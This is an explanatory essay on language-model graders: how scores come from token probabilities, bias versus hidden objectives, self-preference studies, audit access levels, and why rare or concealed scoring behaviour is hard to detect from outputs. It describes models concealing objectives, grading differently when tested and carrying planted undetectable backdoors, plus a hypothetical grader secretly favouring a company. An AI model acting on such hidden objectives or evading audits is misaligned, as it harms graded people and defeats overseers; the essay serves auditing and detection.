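# Hidden goals and biases in language models that grade without explanation

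## How a language model produces a grade without a reason

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Organisations use these models to write and, increasingly, to grade. A grader is a language model that scores, ranks or judges a person or a piece of work, such as a school essay, a job application or an answer from another language model. Often it returns only a number. An unexplained grade is one that comes with no reason, or with a reason that nobody can rely on to show what caused the grade.

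Someone who receives a grade without a reason cannot see what produced it. The grade may reflect a bias, meaning a systematic dependence on some feature that it is not meant to measure, such as the length of an essay. It may also reflect a hidden objective, an undisclosed outcome that the model promotes across different situations and by different means. How much of this an outsider could find out depends first on how the model produces the number, since every method discards information.

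### Where graders are in use

No More Marking assesses pupils' writing for schools in England and Wales. In a service it offers for the 2026–27 school year, human and AI judges decide which of two pieces of writing is better. Schools Week reported on a trial of the method with 5,251 first-year pupils at 44 secondary schools. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous assessment of that year group, human judges agreed with each other 87% of the time.

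American universities have begun to use graders on applicants. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the process for 2025–26 admissions. One person and one AI reviewer built on a large language model each score an application essay on a 12-point scale. A second person reads the essay only if the two scores differ by more than two points, and staff make the admissions decision. The tool is attractive because it is fast. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reported that it can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a human reader spends two minutes on each.

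Job applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026, alleging that its tools score people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job (HR Brew, 2026). They also allege that they could neither view the information about them nor correct it (Fortune, 2026). By April the case was in federal court in California (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). The plaintiffs object to the opacity of the score, whatever kind of model computes it, and want the law on credit reports to apply to it.

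Language models also grade other models' answers. Developers test a new model on thousands of open-ended questions, which produce more answers than people can read. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how researchers instead use "autograders", which apply a rubric and return a score, say from 1 to 10, or a preference between two answers.

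Other graders, called reward models, score answers to train another model. A reward model converts the preferences of people or of an AI system into a numeric reward, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes, and training pushes the other model towards answers that earn a higher reward. Two production examples named in *reward-lens* (2026) are Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. No person receives a grade, but a quirk in the reward can pass into the model that learns from it.

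### From text to number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. To get a written score, the operator puts the rubric and the essay into the prompt and asks for a number. At the point where the number goes, the model assigns probabilities to several possible scores, and the software usually picks the most likely one.

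Suppose that for one essay the model gives the score 60 a probability of 0.5, 65 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2. The likeliest score is 60, and a grader that reports it (a "hard" score) returns 60. The operator can instead weight each score by its probability and add up the results (a "soft" score):

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 + 19.5 + 14 = 63.5

The same model read the same essay, but the two grades differ by 3.5 points because of a choice that the applicant never hears about. Suppose that for a second essay the model gives 60 a probability of 0.5, 55 a probability of 0.3 and 50 a probability of 0.2. Its hard score is also 60, but its soft score is 56.5. The hard scores omit the seven-point difference between the essays' soft scores, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistency between the scores a grader gives and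 the choices it makes when comparing two texts directly. The soft score also loses information, though less. A model split evenly between 57 and 70 would also produce a soft score of 63.5, which would not show the split.

The discarded probabilities contain information about quality. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) took pairs of answers and checked whether a grader favoured the one people had preferred. The average score, weighted by probability, did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 on one of their two test sets, the most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs. In those tied pairs, the average favoured the better answer about 72% of the time.

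The scale also affects the grade. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Each range gave the closest agreement with human marks in at least one combination, so no range is a neutral default.

An operator who cannot see the probabilities can estimate the average score by having the model grade the same text many times and averaging the results. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) uses about 100 repetitions. For the first essay above, whose possible scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, 100 repetitions would estimate the average to within about 0.4 points (one standard error). This works only if the software draws each score at random according to the probabilities. If it always picks the most likely score, all 100 repetitions return 60.

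A grader can also choose between two texts, or answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a solution is correct. These verdicts contain even less information than a score. If the model puts 51% of its probability on "yes" for one solution and 99% for another, both get a "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the verdict as a one-bit remnant of the underlying probabilities, and its baseline is the share of probability on "yes" among all tokens that mean yes or no. The order of two texts can affect which one the grader chooses, so Wang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

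To get from choices to scores takes a statistical model. The usual one, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each text a strength and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the strengths of texts A and B. Equal strengths give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

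Most reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, until preferred answers tend to score higher. A reward model usually starts as the same kind of network that generates text, with a different last step. A text generator computes a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, while a reward model multiplies its final internal values by a fixed set of weights and adds the results to get one number. It does this at every token of the answer, but the standard recipe keeps only the number from the last token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains.

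The reward has no unit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that training gives meaning only to differences between rewards, so a reward of 3 is neither a mark out of ten nor a probability of being right. Adding 100 to every reward would leave each predicted preference unchanged. Some reward models have several outputs instead of one, but these are also numbers.

Many graders output only a number, partly because this takes less computation. *CAMEL* (2026) notes that a reward model with a purely numeric output is efficient and stable, whereas a generative one, which writes out a judgement before its verdict, needs more computation for each token it writes. Asking for reasons also changes the grade. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain itself briefly before scoring, the spread of its probabilities on the same test set shrank from the equivalent of about 10 points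 on a 100-point scale to about 4. Across the four models tested, averaged scores were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. An operator who wants the most accurate score may therefore have good reason not to ask for an explanation.

### Three ways of failing to explain

A grader may be unable to give a reason because its makers built it to output only a number. A reward model with a single numerical output, for example, cannot produce text. A general-purpose language model may also give only a score because its instructions allow nothing else, but its operator could change those instructions and ask for a reason.

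Other graders write a reason, but the reason did not cause the score. For example, a grader might give an essay 58 and blame a weak conclusion, when something else lowered the mark and the essay would have got 58 even with a strong conclusion. This can happen whether the comment comes before or after the score. Language models have given such misleading reasons in experiments. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually determined the output, and a fluent comment can still be unfaithful.

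A grader may also detect a flaw that it cannot describe. Its internal activity differs between essays with the flaw and essays without it, and the grade changes accordingly, but the model gives no useful description of the flaw when asked. It need not give a false reason either. The information is in the network and affects the grade, but the model does not use it when generating descriptions.

These three cases call for different remedies. Allowing comments helps if the grader's instructions had forbidden them. If the grader's comments are unfaithful, allowing them only gives the applicant a misleading explanation. If the model cannot describe what it detects, an investigator has to look for the cause by experimenting on the inputs or inspecting the network. A more ordinary possibility is that the grader wrote a good reason and the organisation that runs it passed on only the score.

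### What an observer can see

An investigator's methods depend on their access to the model. Black-box access lets them only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its internal activity as it reads a text. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe a range of "grey-box" arrangements in between, where the auditor sees some of the inner workings. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor might have extensive access of one kind and none of another.

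Casper and colleagues classify the probabilities behind an output as grey-box information, while *Auditing the Judge* classifies them as black-box because some commercial services return them along with the text. Casper and colleagues' stricter definition of black-box suits grading better, because an organisation can easily publish a score and keep the probabilities to itself. Even a service that returns probabilities may return only some of them. One commercial interface examined in *Auditing the Judge* gives them for only the 20 most likely tokens, so on a scale from 0 to 100, the probabilities of at least 81 of the 101 possible scores would be missing.

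*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) ranks the levels of access an auditor can have to a model. At the lowest level, black-box access, the auditor sees only the output. The next level adds the raw scores or log probabilities used to produce the output, and each further level adds one more layer of the network, from the last layer back towards the first. The paper treats the number of queries the auditor may make as a separate measure, which matters a good deal for grades. An applicant who submits one essay and receives one mark has, in practice, less than black-box access, because a black-box auditor can change the essay and submit it again.

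### The scholarship grader

In a hypothetical example, a foundation awards scholarships based on an essay, and a language model gives each essay a score from 0 to 100 and no other output. The scores roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. The pass mark is 60, so about half of the applicants pass.

The grader adjusts scores in two ways that the rubric does not mention. It takes 2 points off essays written in a certain dialect, which affects about 1,000 of every 10,000 applicants, and adds 5 points to essays that favour one particular company, which affects about 10.

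Both amounts are small compared with the usual spread of marks, but they decide the outcome near the pass mark. The deduction is a sixth of a standard deviation, and the bonus is a little over two fifths. An essay in the dialect that would otherwise have scored 61 gets 59 and fails. An essay that would have scored 56 gets 61 and passes if it speaks well of the company. The applicant who fails sees only the final mark, and nobody outside the foundation knows about the deduction or the bonus.

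## Bias, hidden objectives and random error

The scholarship applicant whose essay should have scored 61 received 59. From the mark alone, the applicant cannot tell a deduction for dialect from an unlucky marking, or from a fair judgement of a weaker essay. These possibilities correspond to the parts of a simple sum:

grade = merit + systematic error + random error

Merit is the mark an essay should get, given the purpose of the grade. Systematic error is the amount the grader adds or subtracts every time it marks that essay under the same conditions. Random error changes from one marking to the next and averages out to zero. In the scholarship example, the systematic error is −2 for an essay in the dialect, +5 for one that praises the company, +3 for one with both features and 0 for any other essay.

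Some systematic error affects everyone equally. If a grader takes 5 points off every essay, the ranking stays the same, although more people will fall below a fixed pass mark. Bias is the part of systematic error that depends on a feature irrelevant to the grade's purpose.

### What repeated grading can separate

Averaging many markings of the same essay reduces the random error but leaves merit and systematic error unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay graders, Sunkavalli (2026) writes that replication "sharpens a biased number". Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The essay in the dialect has a merit of 61 and an average grade of 59, so a single marking gives it about a 40% chance of reaching the pass mark of 60. If the foundation averages 100 markings, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points and the essay's chance of passing falls to under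 1%. An equally good essay in standard English goes from about a 60% chance to over 99%. Averaging makes the grades more consistent, but it also means that the two-point deduction determines the result in almost every case like this one.

Random error can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two graders repeatedly score answers to 29 questions and found that 44.7% of the variance came from differences between repeated scores of the same answer. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The paper attributes the other 55.3% of the variance to differences in answer quality, but a grader's consistent preference for, say, confident answers would also be counted in that share, and repeated scoring cannot separate the two.

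Comparing different graders reveals some of the systematic error. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the spread of scores across three graders with the spread across ten runs of a single grader. The spread across graders was two to four times as large, so chance does not explain the disagreement. Sunkavalli found that the harshest and most lenient of 12 graders differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale. Differences like these show that at least one grader is wrong, but not which one. If every grader deducts two points for dialect, comparing them does not reveal that bias.

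Statistics meant to measure a grader's reliability without correct answers have the same problem. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built a set of short answers with known correct verdicts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a list of ten claims. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, even though 4.72% of the model's verdicts were wrong. The two values were close because the coefficient depends mainly on how the test answers vary. Only the comparison with the correct verdicts showed the errors and their direction. The model credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the claims they contained.

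Whether an error is systematic or random also depends on what counts as a repetition. If the foundation rewords its instructions each year, the effect of the wording varies from year to year and looks random over a decade. But the effect is systematic for this year's applicants, who all face the same wording. Zhu notes that repeated sampling with one prompt measures only the noise in how the model picks its output, so an auditor has to vary the wording to measure its effect.

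### Merit depends on the purpose

An auditor cannot call an adjustment an error without knowing what the grade is for. Spelling is irrelevant if the foundation wants to reward good arguments, but a grader should count it heavily if the foundation wants to find people who can start work as copy editors.

Even a precise rubric can allow more than one "true" score. In Zhu's test, merit could mean the number of listed claims in an answer, or command of the whole topic, of which the ten claims are only a sample. A grader that gets every verdict right is 100% accurate by the first standard. By the second, a common statistical method puts the same grader's accuracy at 78% when the pass mark is five claims, because a different set of ten claims might have produced a different result.

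Some findings do not need a standard of merit. Sunkavalli measured the graders' severity relative to human marks, then relative to the average of the AI graders. The order of the graders and the 219-point spread stayed the same, but any claim that a grader was too harsh depended on the human marks. Similarly, an auditor can establish that the scholarship grader takes 2 points off essays in the dialect without deciding whether it should. To call the deduction a bias, the auditor needs to know the foundation's purpose, preferably from a document written before the audit.

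### What makes an objective different

A biased grader raises or lowers grades in response to a particular feature of an essay, whereas a grader with a hidden objective chooses grades to bring about some outcome. An auditor who knows that objective can predict how the grader will treat essays unlike any the auditor has seen.

Suppose one scholarship grader adds 5 points to any essay that praises a particular company and has no other bias. A second grader adds the same 5 points but also marks down the company's critics and favours essays that praise its business partners. Both graders give the same mark to an essay that praises the company but not its partners, so an auditor who tests only such essays will not find the difference.

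The lower marks for critics are fairly weak evidence of an objective, because a single feature, the essay's attitude to the company, could explain both the bonus and the deduction. The higher marks for partners are stronger evidence, particularly if their essays never mention the company. Their link to the other essays is that raising their marks may also help the company.

A still better test is to change the consequences of a grade. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so blocking the pipe is not its goal. For the scholarship grader, an auditor could add to the instructions that the company must pay a penalty for every winner who praises it. A fixed bonus would stay at 5 points, whereas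 a grader that promotes the company's profits should reduce the bonus or turn it into a deduction.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system may fail to act on a goal because it lacks the ability. A grader that does not know who the company's partners are will treat them like anyone else, whatever its objective. The auditor should first check that the grader can identify the partners and understand the penalty.

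### Undisclosed, unknown and concealed

"Hidden" can mean several things. A property is undisclosed if nobody has told the people it affects. The foundation might know about the bonus for praising the company and leave it out of the rules. A property is unknown to the developer if nobody who built the grader has noticed it, which could easily be true of the dialect deduction if it came from patterns in the training text. A property is actively concealed if someone, or the model itself, does something that makes it harder to find.

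A property of a grader can be undisclosed, unknown to its developers or concealed by the model, and these can occur separately or together. A hidden objective, as defined here, must be undisclosed but need not be unknown or concealed. Developers may know about an objective that the model conceals, as in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), where researchers trained a model not to admit its objective. A model could also conceal something its developers have never noticed. A grader that outputs only numbers cannot lie in words, but it could still grade differently when tested. These differences matter to an investigator because the developer's records may reveal an undisclosed property but will not contain an unknown one, and because concealment makes even a clean test result less reassuring.

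### Long essays and dialect

Graders tend to reward longer essays, which may reflect merit as well as bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from clinicians and then ranked all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. But the rubric included completeness, and a complete answer usually takes more words. In Zhu's test set, where the correct marks were known, the number of sentences correlated with merit at 0.63.

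Length bias is the effect of an answer's length on its score when the relevant content stays the same. Padding an essay with repetition, for example, should not raise its mark. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers still received high scores when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Completeness cannot explain those scores, because the answers did not address the questions.

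The dialect deduction is less clearly bias if the foundation adds standard English to the rubric. If the rubric allows up to 2 points for it, a 2-point deduction reflects merit as the foundation defines it, but a 4-point deduction includes 2 points of bias. Those extra 2 points may be hard to spot if they appear under another criterion, such as a lower mark for argument. Examiners call this spillover between criteria a halo effect, and Sunkavalli found that asking for each mark separately halved it. It is also fair to question whether a scholarship should reward standard English at all, but that is a criticism of the rubric and would apply even if the grader followed it perfectly.

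### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text that the same model wrote. The simplest measure compares a model's scores for its own answers with its scores for others' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this confuses preference with quality, since a model that writes better answers should give them higher scores.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one by another model, and chose again with the order reversed. A model counted as preferring its own answer only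 if it picked that answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from the share of such cases. This baseline was how often the model picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

| Model | Picked its own answer twice | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
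| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference. Some were poor judges in general. Among the 13 that picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers, five favoured others' and two were close to neutral. Self-preference is therefore common but far from universal, and it also occurs in capable judges.

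The measurement relies on two other language models to classify pairs as equal or unequal in quality, and those models could have biases of their own. On deliberately difficult cases, their classifications matched those of human experts 79.8% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not fully separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text from related models.

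Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general style preferences, but it cannot do so completely. A judge that always picks the answer with more bullet points, and uses more of them than any other model, would pick its own answer every time. In the baseline pairs, the designated answer would have more bullet points only about half the time. The judge would therefore score about +50 points for self-preference, even though it ignores who wrote each answer.

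A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge model had answered badly and compared how strongly it favoured its own answer with how strongly it favoured an equally bad one by another model. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. But for Gemma 2 9B on one set of questions, about half of the original effect remained.

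If self-preference served a goal of promoting the model, it should grow when the model can see who wrote each answer. All eight models tested by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. On the 200 questions that the researchers also ran with the writers' names shown, the advantage instead fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This suggests that a model's answers and rankings reflect the same taste in style or evidence, although a model may not recognise its own name.

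In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 and then score one another's selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. But a selection labelled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than one attributed to another language model, regardless of its actual source.

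A goal of self-promotion explains that result better than a shared taste does. A fixed response to the words "your own" would also explain it, and that would be a bias towards a label. None of these experiments changed what a high score would do for the model, which is the test that could distinguish a goal from a bias. On current evidence, self-preference is a bias, or more likely a few different biases with the same name, and the experiments don't show that it is a goal.

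### Whether a grader that outputs numbers can have a goal

A grader that outputs only numbers can promote an outcome only by raising some grades and lowering others. Any objective it has could therefore be written as a list of dispositions, such as "add 5 points for praise of the company" and "take off 3 for criticism". A sceptic may ask why anyone should also talk about a goal.

One answer is that a goal may be a much shorter description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs with describing it as an "agent" that pursues a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, yet the goal of winning describes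 its moves far more briefly than a list of its weights does. By the same reasoning, a grader that only reacts to essays could still be easier to describe by a goal.

Their method asks how well each account predicts the behaviour. If both start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose an auditor tries two new kinds of essay on the scholarship grader. If the grader has the goal of promoting the company, each kind has a 0.8 chance of producing a shift in the company's favour. If it has only separate dispositions, the chance is 0.1. Both shifts occur. If the auditor initially considered the two explanations equally likely, the probability that the grader has the goal is now 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 98%. But an auditor who expects dispositions to come in clusters, perhaps because the training text was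 favourable to both the company and its partners, might replace 0.1 with 0.5. The probability of the goal would then be only about 72%.

Some evidence suggests that goal-directedness is a stable property of language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across four tasks. Those tasks involved more than returning a number, so the finding does not apply directly to graders.

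*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour so far is consistent with all three. The scholarship grader's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. If the grader still awards the bonus despite the threat of a financial penalty, it might have no goal, or it might be promoting the company's reputation at the expense of its profits. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference.

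Many objectives can explain the same behaviour, and more evidence can reduce this ambiguity but not remove it. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a range of possible objectives instead of one. In small models trained to produce less toxic text, the range narrowed with more examples.

It may also be unclear whose goal a hidden objective is. Kenton and colleagues note that a trained system with fixed weights generally won't adapt when the consequences of its actions change, but the system and its training process together will. If the company changes its name and the grader keeps rewarding the old one, the grader has only a fixed bonus for that name. If the developer then retrains the grader to reward the new name, the objective is the developer's. A language model can also adapt to facts in its instructions without retraining, so the penalty test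 is worth trying on the grader alone.

Attributing a goal to a grader is useful to an auditor when it predicts grades that the existing list of dispositions does not. It also affects how to repair the grader. Retraining it to ignore praise would remove a simple bonus for praise, but a grader that aims to promote the company could still do so through the marks it gives critics and partners.

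## Why grades alone do not reveal what produced them

Suppose an auditor has 3,000 scholarship essays, the grade that each one received and nothing else. A simple argument suggests that the auditor cannot find out what produced the grades:

1. The auditor sees a finite number of graded essays.
2. Many scoring rules would give exactly those grades.
3. Some of those rules disagree about other essays, including essays whose grades matter.
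4. Without a reason that the auditor can trust, nothing in the grades favours one of those rules over the rest.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, a grade of 65 may or may not include the 5-point bonus for praising the company.

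*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a model completely from its outputs alone. For example, an essay with 100 places where the writer could have used either of two words has about 10^30 possible versions.

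The second claim is also easy to show. If an auditor takes any rule that fits the 3,000 grades and changes the grade it would give to one essay outside the sample, the new rule fits just as well. The auditor can repeat this indefinitely. Laudan attacks most uses of the idea in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, but even he accepts that any finite evidence fits indefinitely many conflicting theories.

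Whether the rules disagree about cases that matter depends on how the test essays differ from the essays the grader will score later. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, though a driver in a snowy region drives in it on nearly every trip. Similarly, 1 in 1,000 scholarship essays nationwide might praise the company, but 1 in 5 might do so in a town where it is the main employer.

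*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a hypothesis about a model as verifiable by a test only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same results. By that standard, a clean test result identifies a group of models that behave alike under the test, and the auditor cannot tell which of them is being tested. The paper's main theorem concerns models that react to signs that they are being tested, but the definition applies to any grader.

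### How many essays it takes to find a rare bonus

If a behaviour affects a share p of essays, the chance that n random essays include none of them is (1 − p)^n. The company bonus affects the 1 in 1,000 essays that praise the company, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The auditor needs 2,995 essays for a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Share of essays affected | Essays needed for a 95% chance of including one | Chance that 1,000 essays include none |
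|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 90% |

Srivastava estimates that to keep the probability of missing a behaviour of frequency ε to at most η, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε random queries. If η is 5% and ε is 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 2,996 queries.

If an auditor checks n random cases and finds no violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean cases the rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. The auditor also learns very little from a clean sample about rates far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the count will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

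These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises the behaviour on sight, which is unrealistic for a 5-point bonus. The bonus lifts an average essay from 60 to 65, but about a third of all essays score 65 or more without it. To find the bonus, the auditor has to compare the average grade of essays that praise the company with the average for other essays. If the two groups are equally good and the second is very large, the auditor needs about 45 essays that praise the company for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. A random sample would have to contain about 45,000 essays to include that many, and the auditor would also have to think of sorting them by their attitude to the company.

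### Conditions made of several features

A bonus may depend on a combination of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the essay mentions a sport or uses the first person, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples that could trigger it. If three features each occur independently in 10% of essays, all three appear together in 1 essay in 1,000. An auditor may have seen each feature hundreds of times without ever seeing all three in the same essay.

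Testing every combination of up to three of the 20 features takes 1,350 comparisons: 20 single features, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At the 5% significance level, a fair grader would produce about 68 false alarms. The auditor can require stronger evidence for each comparison, so that the whole search has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. But finding a 5-point bonus would then take about 140 essays that meet the condition, or 140,000 random essays if only 1 in 1,000 meets it. The search also covers only the features that the auditor thought to list.

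An auditor who can submit essays does not have to wait for rare ones to turn up. If the auditor suspects a bonus for praising the company, they can easily write essays that praise it. The large numbers above apply to random samples and to conditions nobody has guessed.

Choosing essays strategically may not help an auditor find the condition. Srivastava proves that in the worst case, where earlier answers give no clue about which essays meet the condition, each query has the same small chance ε of meeting it, however the auditor chooses. The chance that m queries find it is therefore at most mε. If the condition has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, 100 essays have at most a 10% chance of including one that meets it.

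Srivastava also calculates how wrong an estimate of harm can be when the condition is rare in testing and common in use. Suppose a share ε of test cases and a share δ of real cases meet the condition, and L is the extra harm in those cases on a scale from 0 to 1. If a safe grader and a harmful one are equally likely at the start, then for any method of estimating the harm from m random test cases,

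average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

In the company town, δ is 0.2. Suppose L is 1, meaning that the condition always leads to a wrong decision. After 100 essays from the national pool, any estimate of the share of wrong decisions in the town has an average error of at least 4.5 percentage points. After 3,000 essays, that minimum falls to about 0.25 points. So the limit is severe only for small samples, at least when the auditor can recognise a wrong decision immediately, as the theorem assumes.

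Someone may also hide a behaviour deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour in a classifier that no feasible number of queries will find. This does not mean that ordinary biases are undetectable, because a habit of deducting marks that a grader picked up by accident from its training essays is not hidden by cryptography.

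### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Goals are harder to identify than scoring rules, because several goals can lead to the same rule. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it values, from its behavior. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They identified as a key issue that several reward functions can explain the same behavior, which they called degeneracy.

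For a small example, suppose the scholarship grader can give an essay that praises the company 55, 60 or 65, and gives it 65. Four possible reward functions fit that choice:

| What the grader might value | Value of 55 | Value of 60 | Value of 65 | Choice if 65 is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher marks for praise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| The same, ten times as strongly | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
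| Only the highest mark for praise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 55 or 60 |
| Nothing in particular | 5 | 5 | 5 | 55 or 60 |

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the three sources of ambiguity that apply here. A constant reward makes every choice equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which choice is best. Two different rewards may also make the same action best in the situation the observer saw.

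Observing the grader in more varied situations narrows the possibilities. If the auditor makes 65 unavailable and the grader consistently chooses 60, the bottom two rows become unlikely. If the auditor can also attach a known penalty of 1.5 units to a grade of 65, the first grader will switch to 60, because 2 − 1.5 is less than 1, while the second will still choose 65. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves a general version of this. A single task cannot identify a reward function, but an observer who could watch the agent in every possible task, each with its own known rewards, could identify it up to a constant added to every value, which has no effect on behaviour.

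That result assumes an agent that always chooses what is best by its own values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption, and the ambiguity returns in a worse form. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions. Three combinations of the two would explain the company bonus:

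- The grader has the goal of helping the company and is good at pursuing it.
- The grader has the goal of harming the company and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The grader has no goal, and its planner adds 5 points for praise whatever the reward.

All three accounts predict the same grade for every possible essay, so unlimited data would not distinguish them. Preferring simple explanations does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program for the second account is barely longer than one for the first, since it only reverses two signs, and that accounts with no real goal are among the simplest. People dismiss the second account because they assume that an agent is usually competent at getting what it wants, which may be sensible but does not come from the grades.

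The difference between these accounts does not affect this year's applicants. But it could matter after an upgrade, if a more competent grader with the goal of harming the company stopped acting against that goal and started marking down praise.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods that look inside the network, like behavioural ones, have trouble separating a goal from a slightly more specific one. For example, an auditor who finds internal activity linked to the company's success would still have to work out which kind of success, and over what period.

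### Some rules are more credible than others

The argument so far treats every rule that fits the grades as a serious candidate. Laudan objects that theories do not necessarily deserve equal belief just because they all fit the evidence. A rule that adds 5 points only to essays of exactly 413 words that mention a lighthouse may fit all 3,000 grades, but the auditor would still be right to ignore it until some evidence favored it.

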